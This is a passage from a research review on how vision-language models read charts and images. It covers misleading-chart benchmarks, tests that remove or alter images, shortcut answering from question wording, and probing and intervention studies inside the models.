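Some small changes to a chart's design also make people give wrong answers. Suppose a bar chart shows only the summer figures from the ferry example, 68 thousand passengers on the North route and 74 thousand on the South route. If the vertical axis starts at 60 instead of zero, the South bar is 1.75 times as tall as the North bar, although the route carried only 9% more passengers. A reader who judges by the heights of the bars will think the difference is far larger than it is, though one who checks the axis can still answer correctly.

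Seto and colleagues tested whether their three models could recognise such problems. They used 2,855 misleading charts from an existing benchmark, *Misleading ChartQA*, and 285 charts from which they had removed the misleading element. The models received definitions of possible flaws, such as a missing legend or an inappropriate scale, and had to list all that applied to each chart. For a chart without flaws, the correct response was an empty list.

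If *A* is the set of flaws in the reference answer and *R* is the set that the model names, the score is the number of flaws in both sets divided by the number in either:

|*A* ∩ *R*| / |*A* ∪ *R*|.

If a chart's only flaw is a missing legend, and the model lists that flaw and two others, it scores one-third. On a corrected chart, the model scores 1 for an empty list and 0 for anything else.

All three models did poorly overall, mainly because they named flaws that weren't in the reference answers. These are the average numbers of such false alarms per chart:

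| Model | Misleading charts | Corrected charts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.8 | 2.2 |

The models raised about as many false alarms on corrected charts as on misleading ones. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, although it had the lowest score on the rebuilt VLAT. Being able to read values from a chart evidently doesn't guarantee being able to judge whether the chart is fair.

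Some of the false alarms may be reasonable criticisms. The most common one across the three models was that a chart was too small, which is partly a matter of opinion. The benchmark also lists only one flaw per chart, so a model that correctly noticed a second would lose marks. Seto and colleagues left a human baseline for future work, so the results can't yet show whether the models are worse than people at spotting misleading charts.

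*ChartAttack* (Ortiz-Barajas, Tonglet and colleagues, 2026), which included people in its research, tested how much misleading designs reduce readers' accuracy on questions about bar and line charts. It compared 19 models' answers about sound charts with their answers about misleading charts of the same data. On charts from PlotQA, every model did worse on the misleading versions, by 4.4 to 26.6 percentage points and by 17.2 on average. The average drop was about 12 points on each of two other datasets, ChartQA and ChartX.

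The models that did best on the sound charts usually lost the most points. LLaVA-1.6 models scored 28–44% on sound charts and lost 4 to 10 points, while the larger InternVL-3.5 models and the Ovis-2.5 models scored 80–86% and lost 22 to 27 points. This is partly because weaker models have fewer correct answers to lose. Ortiz-Barajas and colleagues note that larger models were generally less likely to lose any given correct answer.

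For each misleading chart, the researchers also specified a wrong answer that the design was likely to suggest. This makes it possible to distinguish charts that deceived the models from charts that were just hard to read. These are average results for the designs with the largest effects on PlotQA charts:

| Design | Fall in accuracy | Correct answers that changed to the suggested wrong answer |
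|---|---|---|
| Stacked bars or lines | 41.5 points | 20.0% |
| 3D effects | 30.6 points | 10.7% |
| Inverted axis | 19.4 points | 15.6% |
| Logarithmic scale | 18.8 points | 6.9% |
| Marks out of proportion to their values | 18.8 points | 9.6% |

The inverted axis seems to have lowered accuracy mainly by deception, because the share of answers that changed to the suggested one is close to the total fall in accuracy. A model that took the higher end of a line for the higher value would make this mistake. With 3D effects and logarithmic scales, the share of answers that changed to the suggested one is much smaller than the fall in accuracy. Most of the lost answers were wrong in some other way, as they would be if the design had just made the values harder to estimate. Ineffective colours had almost no effect.

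The falls in accuracy are probably larger than they would be with ordinary misleading charts. Ortiz-Barajas and colleagues kept only questions where a misleading design had fooled at least two of three other models, which had answered the same questions correctly on the sound charts. The researchers acknowledge that this selection may favour designs that work well against models.

The human study had 48 participants in two groups. Both groups first answered questions about sound charts and did about equally well. In the second phase, one group saw more sound charts and got 88.3% of the answers right, while the other saw misleading charts and got 71.9% right. The misleading designs therefore lowered people's accuracy by about 16 points, close to the models' average loss of 17. This similarity suggests that not all of the models' loss is evidence of brittleness.

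The average for all 19 models includes weak ones that had little accuracy to lose. Models that scored 80–86% on sound charts are a better match for people who scored 88%, and their losses of 22–27 points exceed the human loss by roughly 6–10 points. That gap is only a rough estimate of how much of the loss is specific to models, because people and models may not have seen the same mix of designs. A fairer comparison would test both on the same charts and report the loss for each design, since an inverted axis might mislead people and models equally while 3D effects might mislead one much more than the other.

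## Tests with missing images and altered pictures

If a model can answer a question without seeing the chart, changing the chart may not change its answer. Researchers test for this by removing the image or by altering a picture of something the model already knows. Most of these experiments use photographs, medical scans and diagrams, so they also show the problem isn't limited to charts.

### Questions without images

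A score on an image-free test means little until we know what guessing would score. With four options, random guessing gets about 25%, but that baseline is often too low because the correct answers aren't evenly spread among the options. If the answer to 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions is "yes", random guessing gets about 50 right, but always answering "yes" gets 70.

Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, found large imbalances in the answers to real benchmarks. In VSI-Bench, which tests spatial reasoning about rooms, the answer to more than half of the counting questions is 2. Among CV-Bench's questions about which object is closer, 64 include books, and books are the right answer to 60 of them. The baseline is close to zero for an open-ended question that asks for a number, like the one about the ferries.

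A correct answer without the image shows that the question can be answered without it, but not that the model ignores the image when it has one. A model asked for the South route's busiest season might guess summer from general knowledge when it has no chart, yet read the chart properly when it has one. The data-changed variant, in which the peak moves to autumn, would help show whether the model uses the chart, because a model that ignored it would still answer summer. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares models' answers with and without images, but treats the result only as a proxy, since the output alone can't show whether a model used the image.

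Models mostly need the right chart to answer ChartQA questions. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tested five models on 400 questions, 100 from each of their four categories of question and chart, and replaced each chart with either a blank image or an unrelated chart. Scores in the individual categories ranged from 0 to 21%. The best model answered 54 of the 400 questions correctly with blank images and 44 with unrelated charts, while the worst answered none correctly with blank images and 8 with unrelated charts.

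When given the correct charts, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored between 66% and 94% on the larger sets from which these questions came. ChartQA questions therefore mostly require something from the chart, though Tang and colleagues' transcripts showed that this is often only its text. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues report that models sometimes gave the benchmark's answer even when it was false in the real world. They suspect contamination, because general knowledge can't explain those answers.

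Some other benchmarks are far easier to answer without seeing the images. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images and videos from three medical and three general benchmarks, and tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. On average, the models kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with the images and videos. The figures for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones towards the top.

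This ratio doesn't subtract the accuracy expected from guessing. On four-option questions, a model that scored 35% with images and 25% without them would have "kept" 71% of its accuracy, even though random guessing would also score 25%. But guessing can't explain the whole result. GPT-5.1 did markedly worse when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without saying so. A test without images can therefore underestimate how much a model can do from text if the model is told that the image is missing.

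The same team asked models about images that were not provided, in 20 subject areas. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time, and most did so 90–100% of the time when the prompt included instructions common in benchmark tests. A model's detailed description of a chart is therefore weak evidence that it used the image.

### Finding and removing blind questions

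A model can answer questions correctly without seeing the images by using knowledge of the world or patterns in the questions. To separate the two, Brown and colleagues split a benchmark's questions into five parts, trained a language model on the text and answers of four, and tested it on the fifth. They repeated this for each part. Training raised the model's score on VSI-Bench from 24.7 to 42.7, so that benchmark's wording and answers contain patterns a model can learn. On MMMU, which tests expert knowledge, the score hardly changed, from 34.2 to 33.6. Yet GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without images, which suggests it already knew the answers.

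A model can outscore experts on an image benchmark using only patterns in the text. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On new questions from the same benchmark, it outscored the leading vision-language models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

One remedy is to remove the questions that models can answer without the image. *DatBench* (2026) describes doing this with 27 models. In its "General" category, more than 70% of the examples were answerable without the image. The filter needs a sensible threshold for how many models must answer a question correctly before it is removed, because if 27 models guessed independently at a four-option question, at least one would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

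Filtering by blind score can also miss patterns that models haven't learned yet. On the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench, Brown and colleagues' language model scored 25.5 before training, about the same as its 24.2 on MMStar, a benchmark already filtered to remove questions that models could answer without the image. After training, it gained 13.6 points on VSI-Bench but only 5.4 on MMStar.

Brown and colleagues then used answer statistics to remove 54% of VSI-Bench's questions. The score of a video model trained on similar questions fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without the videos, but only from 57.1 to 48.7 with them. The gap grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points, whereas removing the same number of questions at random left it at 12.4. The remaining questions therefore depended more on vision, at least for this model.

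Carefully written questions can avoid much of the problem. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) reports on a benchmark whose questions were generated from the images. On its easiest questions, six open models lost between 34 and 61 points when the images were removed.

### When the image stays but hardly matters

Tests that keep the image give better evidence that a model makes little use of it. *SurgCheck* (2026) describes a model trained to answer questions about surgical images. On questions about what a surgeon was doing, the model scored 79.4% with the images and 72.6% without them. The researchers then reworded the questions to remove hints, for example by replacing the name of an instrument with "tool". The images and correct answers stayed the same, but accuracy fell to 29.7%. The model evidently relied on the wording, although unfamiliar phrasing could explain some of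 the fall.

*Seeing without Looking* (2026) leaves the question unchanged and deletes visual tokens at random. With three-quarters of the tokens gone, two open models lost only about 3% of their accuracy on POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. This result may not hold for charts. A chair can cover dozens of tokens, so a quarter of them may be enough to recognise it, but the end of a bar may fall within a single token. Deleting that token could remove the value needed to answer a chart question.

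### Familiar pictures with one change

Tests without images don't detect when a model recognises what is in a picture and answers from memory. For example, a model can't answer "How many legs does this animal have?" without a picture, but if it recognises a dog, it can say four without counting. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Vision Language Models are Biased* by altering pictures of familiar things. They used an image generator to add a leg to each of 91 animals and checked the results by hand. They also altered logos, flags, chess positions and game boards, usually by adding or removing one element.

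One further task used optical illusions, half of them altered so that the well-known answer was wrong. Another used grids that followed an invented pattern except in one cell. Vo and colleagues made every picture in three sizes, for a total of 1,392 images.

They tested five models from 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five answered every question about a separate set of unaltered pictures correctly. The researchers later tested GPT-5, also from 2025, on the main set:

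| Pictures | Images | Average of five models | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals with an extra leg | 273 | 2% | 5% |
| Altered logos | 207 | 6% | 15% |
| Altered flags | 120 | 9% | 26% |
| Chessboards with a piece removed or replaced | 144 | 26% | 85% |
| Game boards with a row or column added or removed | 84 | 2% | 18% |
| Optical illusions, original and altered | 396 | 51% | 48% |
| Grids with one odd cell | 168 | 22% | 18% |
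| Average of the seven tasks | – | 17% | 31% |

The illusions came with yes-or-no questions, so guessing would score about 50%. Without the illusions, the averages fall to 11% for the five models and 28% for GPT-5. Most of GPT-5's improvement came from chess pieces, and it still miscounted the legs of nearly every altered animal. Grok-4, another model from 2025, averaged 18% over the seven tasks. All these models are more than a year older than those of December 2026, so their scores can't show whether the newest models have the same weakness.

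The perfect scores on unaltered pictures don't prove that the models could count, because recall would have given the same answers. The errors are more informative, because 76% of the five models' answers across the seven tasks were the ones Vo and colleagues had predicted from the familiar version or the surrounding pattern. When the models miscounted legs, they gave the animal's normal number 94% of the time. The errors weren't due to chance, since two of the models mostly repeated their answers over five runs. People could count the legs almost perfectly after looking for two seconds.

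Vo and colleagues used LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small open model, to check whether a model might also give the usual answer because it can't make out the fifth leg. A simple classifier trained on the output of the model's visual encoder correctly distinguished four-legged from five-legged mammals 95% of the time. The complete model output "four" for more than 99% of the five-legged ones. In this model, at least, the information reached the language model but didn't determine the answer.

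Removing the backgrounds raised the five models' average accuracy from 17% to 38% and cut the share of predicted answers from 76% to 35%. Writing the subject's name above the picture lowered accuracy by 4.5 points. Telling the models to answer only from what was visible raised it by just 1.9 points.

The effect of the name is relevant to charts because most have a title that identifies their subject. A map labelled as US unemployment could prompt a model to recall a figure, just as a shoe brand's name prompts it to recall the brand's usual number of stripes. But few charts show anything as well known as the number of legs on a dog, and a model can't recall passenger numbers for an invented ferry route.

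The grids are a better guide to charts with unfamiliar data. Vo and colleagues had made up the patterns, so the models had nothing to recall, yet 43% of the models' answers matched what the surrounding cells suggested. On a line chart, the equivalent error would be reading a point as part of the trend when the line dips there. Models can therefore make this kind of mistake without any memory of the picture, but the grids don't measure how often they make it on charts.

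### Ten versions of one problem

A model that answers correctly for one altered picture may still fail on the next. *DynaMath* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2024) presents 501 programs that each generate many versions of a maths problem, usually with a new picture. A quarter of the problems are about statistics. Chartographer later applied a similar idea to charts from existing benchmarks.

Zou and colleagues generated ten versions of each problem and reported two scores. Let *rᵢⱼ* be 1 if the model answers version *j* of problem *i* correctly, and 0 if it doesn't. For *N* problems with *M* versions each, average accuracy is the ordinary share of correct answers:

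Σᵢ Σⱼ *rᵢⱼ* / *NM*.

Worst-case accuracy is the share of problems for which the model gets every version right:

Σᵢ minⱼ *rᵢⱼ* / *N*.

Suppose a model attempts ten problems with ten versions each and misses one version of every problem. It answers 90 of the 100 questions correctly, so its average accuracy is 90%. But it hasn't solved any problem in all ten versions, so its worst-case accuracy is zero. If all ten mistakes were on the same problem, both average and worst-case accuracy would be 90%.

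Worst-case accuracy is a demanding measure even for a model whose mistakes are pure chance. If a model has an independent 90% chance of solving each version, it will solve all ten only 35% of the time. The last column below applies the same calculation to the average scores from 2024:

| Model | Average accuracy | Worst-case accuracy | Worst case if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.8% | 35.3% | 1.3% |
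| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 34.7% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60.5% | 26.9% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 55.1% | 28.3% | 0.3% |

The worst-case scores are far higher than independent errors would produce, because the models solved some problems reliably and had trouble with others. When Zou and colleagues asked four models the same question five times, the answers matched 92–99% of the time, so random variation between runs explains little of the gap.

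For 22% of the problems, GPT-4o solved some versions but failed others every time. One such problem shows the graph of a function with a sharp corner and asks whether the function is differentiable at zero. GPT-4o tended to place the corner at zero even when the graph showed it elsewhere.

People averaged 77.3%, but the researchers gave them only two versions of each problem, so there is no human worst-case score for all ten versions. If each answer had an independent 77.3% chance of being right, people would solve all ten versions of a problem only about 8% of the time. The low worst-case scores therefore don't show that models are less consistent than people. On the statistics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 78.2% and people averaged 78.0%, but the model's worst-case accuracy was 53.6%.

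Zou and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeated the same answer regardless of the changes in only 4.1% of the problems it got wrong. In a separate analysis of its errors, misreading the figure was the most common cause, at 33%. Stale predictions were also a minority of errors on charts in Chartographer. In Chartographer's more recent results, GPT-5.4 solved all ten variants for 19 of 100 questions. That figure isn't directly comparable with DynaMath's worst-case scores, because ChartMuseum's questions are harder and the figure excludes questions that GPT-5.4 had missed at first.

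### Diagrams and background knowledge

Much of the meaning in diagrams and charts lies in links between parts, such as an arrow joining two boxes or a legend joining a name to a colour. In *Do Vision-Language Models Really Understand Visual Language?*, Hou, Giledereli and colleagues (2024) tested whether models read these links or infer them from background knowledge. They generated simple diagrams of two to nine items, joined some items with random arrows, and asked multiple-choice questions with four options.

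Nine models from 2024 averaged 88% when asked which text label was in a diagram, but only 59% when asked which pair of items was connected. The score for connections rose to 71% when the arrows joined items with related meanings. The diagrams were otherwise designed the same way, so the models seem to have used their knowledge of which items belong together. This knowledge didn't help them count the arrows, and their average score on that task rose by less than a point.

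GPT-4o must still have read many of the arrows, because it identified connected pairs 77% of the time when the arrows were random, and guessing would have given it 25%. It scored 83% when the arrows made sense, so it must also have used its knowledge to fill some of the gaps.

Hou and colleagues also gave GPT-4o a real food web and asked which animal was a predator of another and how many food chains there were. They then deleted all the arrows in one version and replaced them with random ones in another. GPT-4o gave the same answers each time. Its answers evidently came from background knowledge about animals, but the experiment covers only one diagram.

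Some of the team's real diagrams came from AI2D, a collection of textbook diagrams. Later work suggests that many of AI2D's own questions can be answered without the diagrams. *MMGist* (2026) reports 66.7% accuracy on AI2D from the text alone, partly because the wording or the options often leave only one plausible answer.

The chart equivalent of the random arrows is a legend that reassigns colours to different names. GPT-4.1 mini had trouble with such legends in LegendBench, but GPT-5.6 Sol did no worse with them than after harmless edits, so the newest models may not have this weakness in reading links.

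Chi, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Chimera*, tried to separate three shortcuts. They collected 7,500 Wikipedia diagrams, including bar charts and line graphs, and tested 15 open models on 1,500 of them:

| Shortcut | Comparison | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Remembering the picture | The real diagram against a plain graph of the same facts | About 2% |
| Recalling facts | Questions about relations, knowledge and reasoning against questions about naming the parts | About 5% |
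| Using cues in the wording | A blank image against the 25% expected from guessing | About 15% |

The first two estimates are indirect. Models did slightly better on real diagrams than on the plain graphs, but this could be because the graphs were a less familiar design. They also did better on questions about relations and reasoning than on naming parts, which Chi and colleagues had expected to be easiest. The models may have relied on recalled facts, but small labels or similar colours could also have made the parts hard to tell apart. The paper is inconsistent about model size. The gap shrank in larger Qwen models, but the summary describes the recall of facts as more pronounced in larger models.

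The blank-image test is more direct. Some models named parts about as well with a blank image as with the diagram, even though Chi and colleagues had already discarded questions that a model could answer without the image. One question asked which colour represented the television channel ITV4 in a graph. Without the graph, the 90-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 reasoned that the colour would be distinct from those of other channels and correctly chose teal. A guess had a one-in-four chance of being right, so this answer alone doesn't show that the question's wording revealed the colour.

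## Measurements inside the models

Removing or altering a picture can show that a model's answer doesn't depend on it, but not where the model loses the information. Suppose a model misreads the South route's summer bar when the ferry chart has no printed values. The visual encoder may never have recorded where the bar ends, or it may have recorded the position in a form the language model didn't pick up. The language model may also have picked up the right height but misused it, for example by assigning it to the North route. All three faults could produce the same wrong answer, so researchers also examine the vectors the model computes while producing its answer. This requires access to the model's weights, so outside researchers can do it only with open models, and most of those they have examined are small.

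### Probes and attention

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal vectors. To test whether a model records that the South route peaks in summer, they could show it several hundred ferry charts with different data, save a vector from one layer for each chart, and label each vector "summer" or "other". The usual probe multiplies each number in the vector **h** by a weight, adds a constant *b*, and turns the total into a probability:

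*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(**w** · **h** + *b*)).

If the vector were (2, −1), the weights (1.5, 1) and the constant −1, the total would be 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, and the probability of "summer" would be 73%. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and training determines the weights. If the probe does well on new charts, that layer contains the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

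The model may not use the information a probe finds. A probe can also miss information that is present in a form too complicated for it to read, or give the right answer without detecting what it was meant to detect. Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026), in *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, trained probes to report the colour of a node labelled A in simple diagrams. In pilot tests, some probes were almost perfect because they reported whatever colour was in an image patch, without identifying node A. The researchers fixed this by adding diagrams without a node A, for which the probe had to report that the node was missing.

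Attention combines information from other tokens' vectors into each token's vector, using weights that add up to 1. Suppose a prompt has 256 image tokens and 64 text tokens, and 8% of the last token's attention is on the image. If attention were spread evenly, the image would get 80%, ten times as much. The low figure suggests that the model is making little use of the image at that point, though an earlier text token may already contain the image information the model needs. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) classes attention weights as correlations, which need a further experiment, such as disabling part of the model, to establish a cause.

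### The same data as a table and as a chart

In *Encoded but Not Routed*, Kumar, Ho and colleagues (2026) used both methods to study why models check scientific claims less accurately against charts than against tables. Their dataset has 162 claims, each with a table and four charts of the same data. The model has to decide whether the evidence supports or refutes the claim. Three open models gave these shares of correct answers:

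| Evidence | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 67.5% | 80.9% | 69.1% |
| Basic bar chart | 66.0% | 68.5% | 56.2% |
| Bar chart with symbols | 59.9% | 61.1% | 54.9% |
| Line chart | 56.2% | 61.1% | 56.2% |
| "Swapped" chart | 56.8% | 69.1% | 58.0% |

Averaged over the four charts, the smaller Qwen model was 8 points less accurate than it was with tables, the larger one was 16 points less accurate, and InternVL3-8B was 13 points less accurate. With only 162 claims, a gap as small as the smaller Qwen model's 1.5 points on the basic bar chart could be chance. The models also received the tables as text and the charts as images, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the chart format from the general difficulty of reading images.

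The researchers trained probes at every layer to predict whether the evidence supported the claim. One set of probes used the vector of the prompt's last token, where the model begins its response. Another used the average of the vectors of all the tokens in the prompt. The scores below are the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen supported claim above a randomly chosen refuted one, so guessing would score 50%. They come from the best layer in each case:

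| Probe | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token, with table | 72.7% | 83.4% | 72.2% |
| Last token, with basic bar chart | 61.9% | 72.2% | 63.3% |
| Average of all tokens, with basic bar chart | 88.3% | 88.9% | 86.8% |
| Claim only, no evidence | 58.5% | 67.4% | 62.0% |

When the probes used the last token, their scores on tables rose sharply in the late layers. In the larger Qwen model, their scores on charts peaked early and then fell towards chance. When the probes used the average of all tokens, they could recover the answer from charts at every layer. They did better with charts than with tables, where they scored 65–70%. For InternVL3-8B with the basic bar chart, a probe using this average classified 82.7% of the claims correctly, compared with 56.2% for the model itself.

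Kumar and colleagues conclude that the models encode what the charts show but fail to pass it to the position where they form their answer. The probes had an advantage because they were trained on this task and the models weren't. But the same training didn't let the probes beat the models on tables, so it can't fully explain why they did on charts. Choosing the best layer from the test results also inflates the probes' scores, though the contrast between the two kinds of probe on charts held at every layer.

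The point where the information stops is less certain. The average covers the words of the claim as well as the image, and those words come after the image in the prompt, so the model's representations of them can include information from the image. If the probe's signal comes from those representations, some of the information had already passed from the image to the text. The probes trained on claims alone show that wording can't explain the high scores. The researchers don't report a matching test with charts alone, which would show whether the charts for supported and refuted claims differ in a way that a probe could use.

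At the final layer, the last token in the Qwen models gave the image only 4–11% of the attention it would get if attention were spread evenly, compared with 93% in InternVL3-8B. Kumar and colleagues infer that the Qwen models largely bypass the chart, whereas InternVL3-8B attends to it but doesn't integrate the information. Attending to a chart evidently doesn't guarantee reading it well, since InternVL3-8B had the lowest average accuracy on charts.

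The standard prompt included an instruction to think step by step before giving a verdict. The model therefore writes an explanation after the prompt's last token, and it can attend to the chart again while doing so. Low attention to the chart at that token doesn't show that the model never used the chart.

The researchers also asked the models to describe the chart before judging the claim. On the basic bar chart, this raised InternVL3-8B's accuracy by 3.7 points, or six claims. It lowered the larger Qwen model's accuracy by 4.9 points and the smaller one's by 20.3, to 45.7%. The researchers see this as further evidence of two different faults, since a model that has bypassed the chart would have to make up its description. They read five responses where the smaller Qwen model failed but the probe succeeded, and most contained made-up values or names. But a score below 50% on a question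 with two possible answers could also mean that some responses gave no usable verdict.

### What the visual encoder misses

Earlier research attributed the failures more to the encoder. Many vision-language models use CLIP, an encoder trained to match images with their captions. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) searched for pairs of photographs that CLIP represented with nearly the same vector but that DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone, represented very differently. They wrote 300 simple questions about 150 of these pairs, such as whether a dog faces left or right.

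People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. Models got credit for a pair only if they answered both questions correctly, so random guessing would score 25%. All the models except GPT-4V and Gemini scored lower than that. The researchers then sorted the differences between the photographs into nine types and tested larger versions of CLIP trained on more data. These did better on only two types, one of which was colour and appearance. Direction, counting and position remained difficult.

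Tong and colleagues chose the pairs because CLIP gave them similar vectors, so the results don't show how often it confuses ordinary images. Similar vectors can also preserve a difference. The usual measure, cosine similarity, is

**a** · **b** / (|**a**| |**b**|),

which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a similarity of 0.98, but a probe that reads only the second number can always tell them apart. A chart and its copy with the legend colours swapped might differ in the same way, with most of the vector describing what the two have in common.

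*Is CLIP ideal?* (Kang et al., 2025) attributes the problem to the geometry of CLIP's shared space for images and text, which it argues cannot correctly represent several things at once, including which attribute belongs to which object and where objects are. Kang et al. got better results by comparing individual image patches with individual words, so the patches evidently keep details that are lost when whole images are compared. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (Herzog and Wang, 2026) disputes a related theory, that training on captions distorts the distances between CLIP's image vectors. The supposed signs of distortion were similar in DINO, which learns from images without captions.

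*On the Perception Bottleneck of VLMs for Chart Understanding* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether CLIP's vectors could distinguish true captions of charts from false ones. On FigureQA, a set of yes-or-no questions about synthetic charts, CLIP chose the true caption 48.6% of the time, no better than guessing. LLaVA-v1.5-13B, a vision-language model built on CLIP, scored 51.2% on the same set. After the researchers trained LLaVA on charts while keeping CLIP fixed, it scored 78.4%. The training failed when they replaced CLIP's weights with random numbers, so CLIP's vectors must already have contained useful information.

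A better encoder still improved accuracy. With a version of CLIP that the researchers had trained on charts and false captions, the model reached 86.2% on FigureQA. On PlotQA, where many answers are values read from an axis, accuracy rose only from 41.7% to 44.8%. Both parts of the model therefore contributed to its errors. *Multimodal Information Fusion for Chart Understanding* (2026), a survey, calls the encoder a primary bottleneck and links it to bars matched with the wrong axis value, but includes no measurement that separates the encoder's errors from the language model's.

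### Models compared with their own encoders

A direct way to separate the two is to give an encoder and the full model the same task. Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, did this with photographs and paintings. In the matching tasks, one image has a marked point and a second image has four, and the right choice is the point that corresponds to the first. To read the answer from the encoder, the researchers chose the point whose vector was most similar. For the full model, they asked a multiple-choice question. These are the results for a model built on CLIP:

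| Task | Encoder alone | Full model | Full model, blank image | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the same part of two objects | 38.4% | 29.7% | 29.8% | 25% |
| Match the same spot in two views | 53.2% | 18.1% | 24.5% | 25% |
| Match parts with the same function | 29.5% | 17.1% | 14.9% | 25% |
| Choose the nearer object | 85.2% | 62.3% | 61.8% | 50% |
| Match the style of a painting | 76.1% | 53.8% | 43.9% | 50% |
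| Find the odd object out | 50.3% | 32.8% | 30.7% | 25–33% |

On most tasks, the full model did little or no better with the real images than with a blank image, even though its encoder contained enough information to do much better. The same readout mostly still worked on vectors deep inside the language model, so the information hadn't been lost on the way there. Brief training on each task also helped most when it adjusted the language model rather than the encoder or the connector.

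The comparison favored the encoder, however, because the researchers supplied the locations of the marked points, whereas the full model had to find them, read their labels and interpret the question. The encoder also needed an extra network, trained for the purpose, to judge distance. Even the encoder barely beat guessing at matching parts by function, so a better language model could not have helped much on that task.

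Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Need Words*, repeated the comparison with newer models and found that the gap depended on whether the item being matched had a name. With familiar shapes such as stars and circles, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 99.9% of questions correctly, and a readout of its internal vectors scored 100%. With random squiggles, the readout scored 86.1% but the model only 57.1%. Asking the model to reason in words lowered its score to 37.7%. The researchers suggest that models turn what they see into words and compare the words, which fails when no suitable word exists. On a chart, "orange" is enough to pick out the South route, but two similar shades of blue or two slightly different curves would be harder to tell apart in words.

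The gap for squiggles was 45 points in the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL and 29 points in the 8-billion-parameter one. If the gap keeps shrinking as models get larger, the leading closed models may have much less of this problem, but outside researchers can't run the same test on them.

### Changing the activity inside a model

Researchers can test whether a model uses the information that a probe detects by altering the model's internal vectors and checking whether its answer changes. Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, did this with scatter plots in LLaMA-3.2, LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL3. They asked a model the same question about two plots, copied some of the encoder's vectors from one run into the other, and checked whether the answer changed to the answer for the plot the vectors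 came from.

At the encoder's input, swapping the patches that contained data points between the two images changed the answer every time, but this is equivalent to swapping the images. Swaps in deeper layers are more informative. There, swapping only those patches became less effective, and swapping a whole layer worked better than swapping either those patches or all the others. The encoder had evidently spread the information about each point across the image, including the empty background.

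Tartaglini and colleagues trained probes to read the points' coordinates and tested them on combinations of coordinates that were not in the training data. The probes could recover the correct coordinates from the encoder even when the model had stated them wrongly. Giving the models the correct coordinates as text also greatly improved their answers to questions about one or a few points. The researchers therefore conclude that the fault lies in how information passes from the encoder to the language model. But supplying the coordinates generally made answers worse on questions about patterns across many points, such as correlations, so this fault can't account for every error.

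In Qwen3-VL-8B, Yoshida and colleagues replaced the vectors at positions where a probe could read the answer with an average that carried no specific information. Doing this late in the encoder lowered accuracy on the shape of a node by 56 points more than overwriting the same number of random positions, which shows that the model was using what the probe had found. The difference was 52 points at the start of the language model, 10 in the middle and zero near the end, presumably because the information had by then moved from the image tokens to the text.

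The method can't explain Qwen3-VL-8B's worst failure, which was in identifying the direction of an arrow. The model was right only 53.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so its accuracy had almost no room to fall. Yoshida and colleagues report that probes could still detect the direction, but the researchers counted any result above guessing as a success, so the signal may have been weak.

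To match a legend to its bars, a model must bind each name to a colour and each colour to a position. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a simpler test of binding with coloured squares. Swapping the vectors of the squares themselves didn't reliably change a model's answer about their order. Further swaps indicated that the encoder had spread information about the order across the background tokens. If charts work the same way, a probe of only the patches containing a bar could miss information about which bar it is.

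*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) reports the results of swapping vectors between pictures, such as a blue banana and a yellow one, in nine models. Replacing the last token's vector at a chosen layer left 90–98% of the answers unchanged, while replacing the vectors of all tokens had a much larger effect. Most of that effect came from the image tokens, since replacing only the text tokens changed at most 2% of answers. A weak signal at the last token in a middle layer, like the one Kumar and colleagues found for charts, therefore may not matter, because the model can still draw on the image tokens later. A weak signal matters more in the late layers, where the chart signal was also weak.

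Most of these interventions change a model's answer or make it worse, which shows what the model uses but doesn't correct its errors. Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, tried to improve answers without training. They used attention in the deeper layers to locate the relevant parts of an image, then masked the input to highlight them. This raised accuracy in models from the LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families, so at least some of the models' errors came from evidence that they had located but not fully used.

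## Benchmark scores of released models

Outside researchers can't inspect the leading closed models, so most of what they know about how well these models read charts comes from benchmark scores. Two benchmarks usually differ in many ways at once, so a model that does well on one and badly on another may or may not be brittle, though researchers have often interpreted such gaps as signs of brittleness.

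### A stress test from 2024

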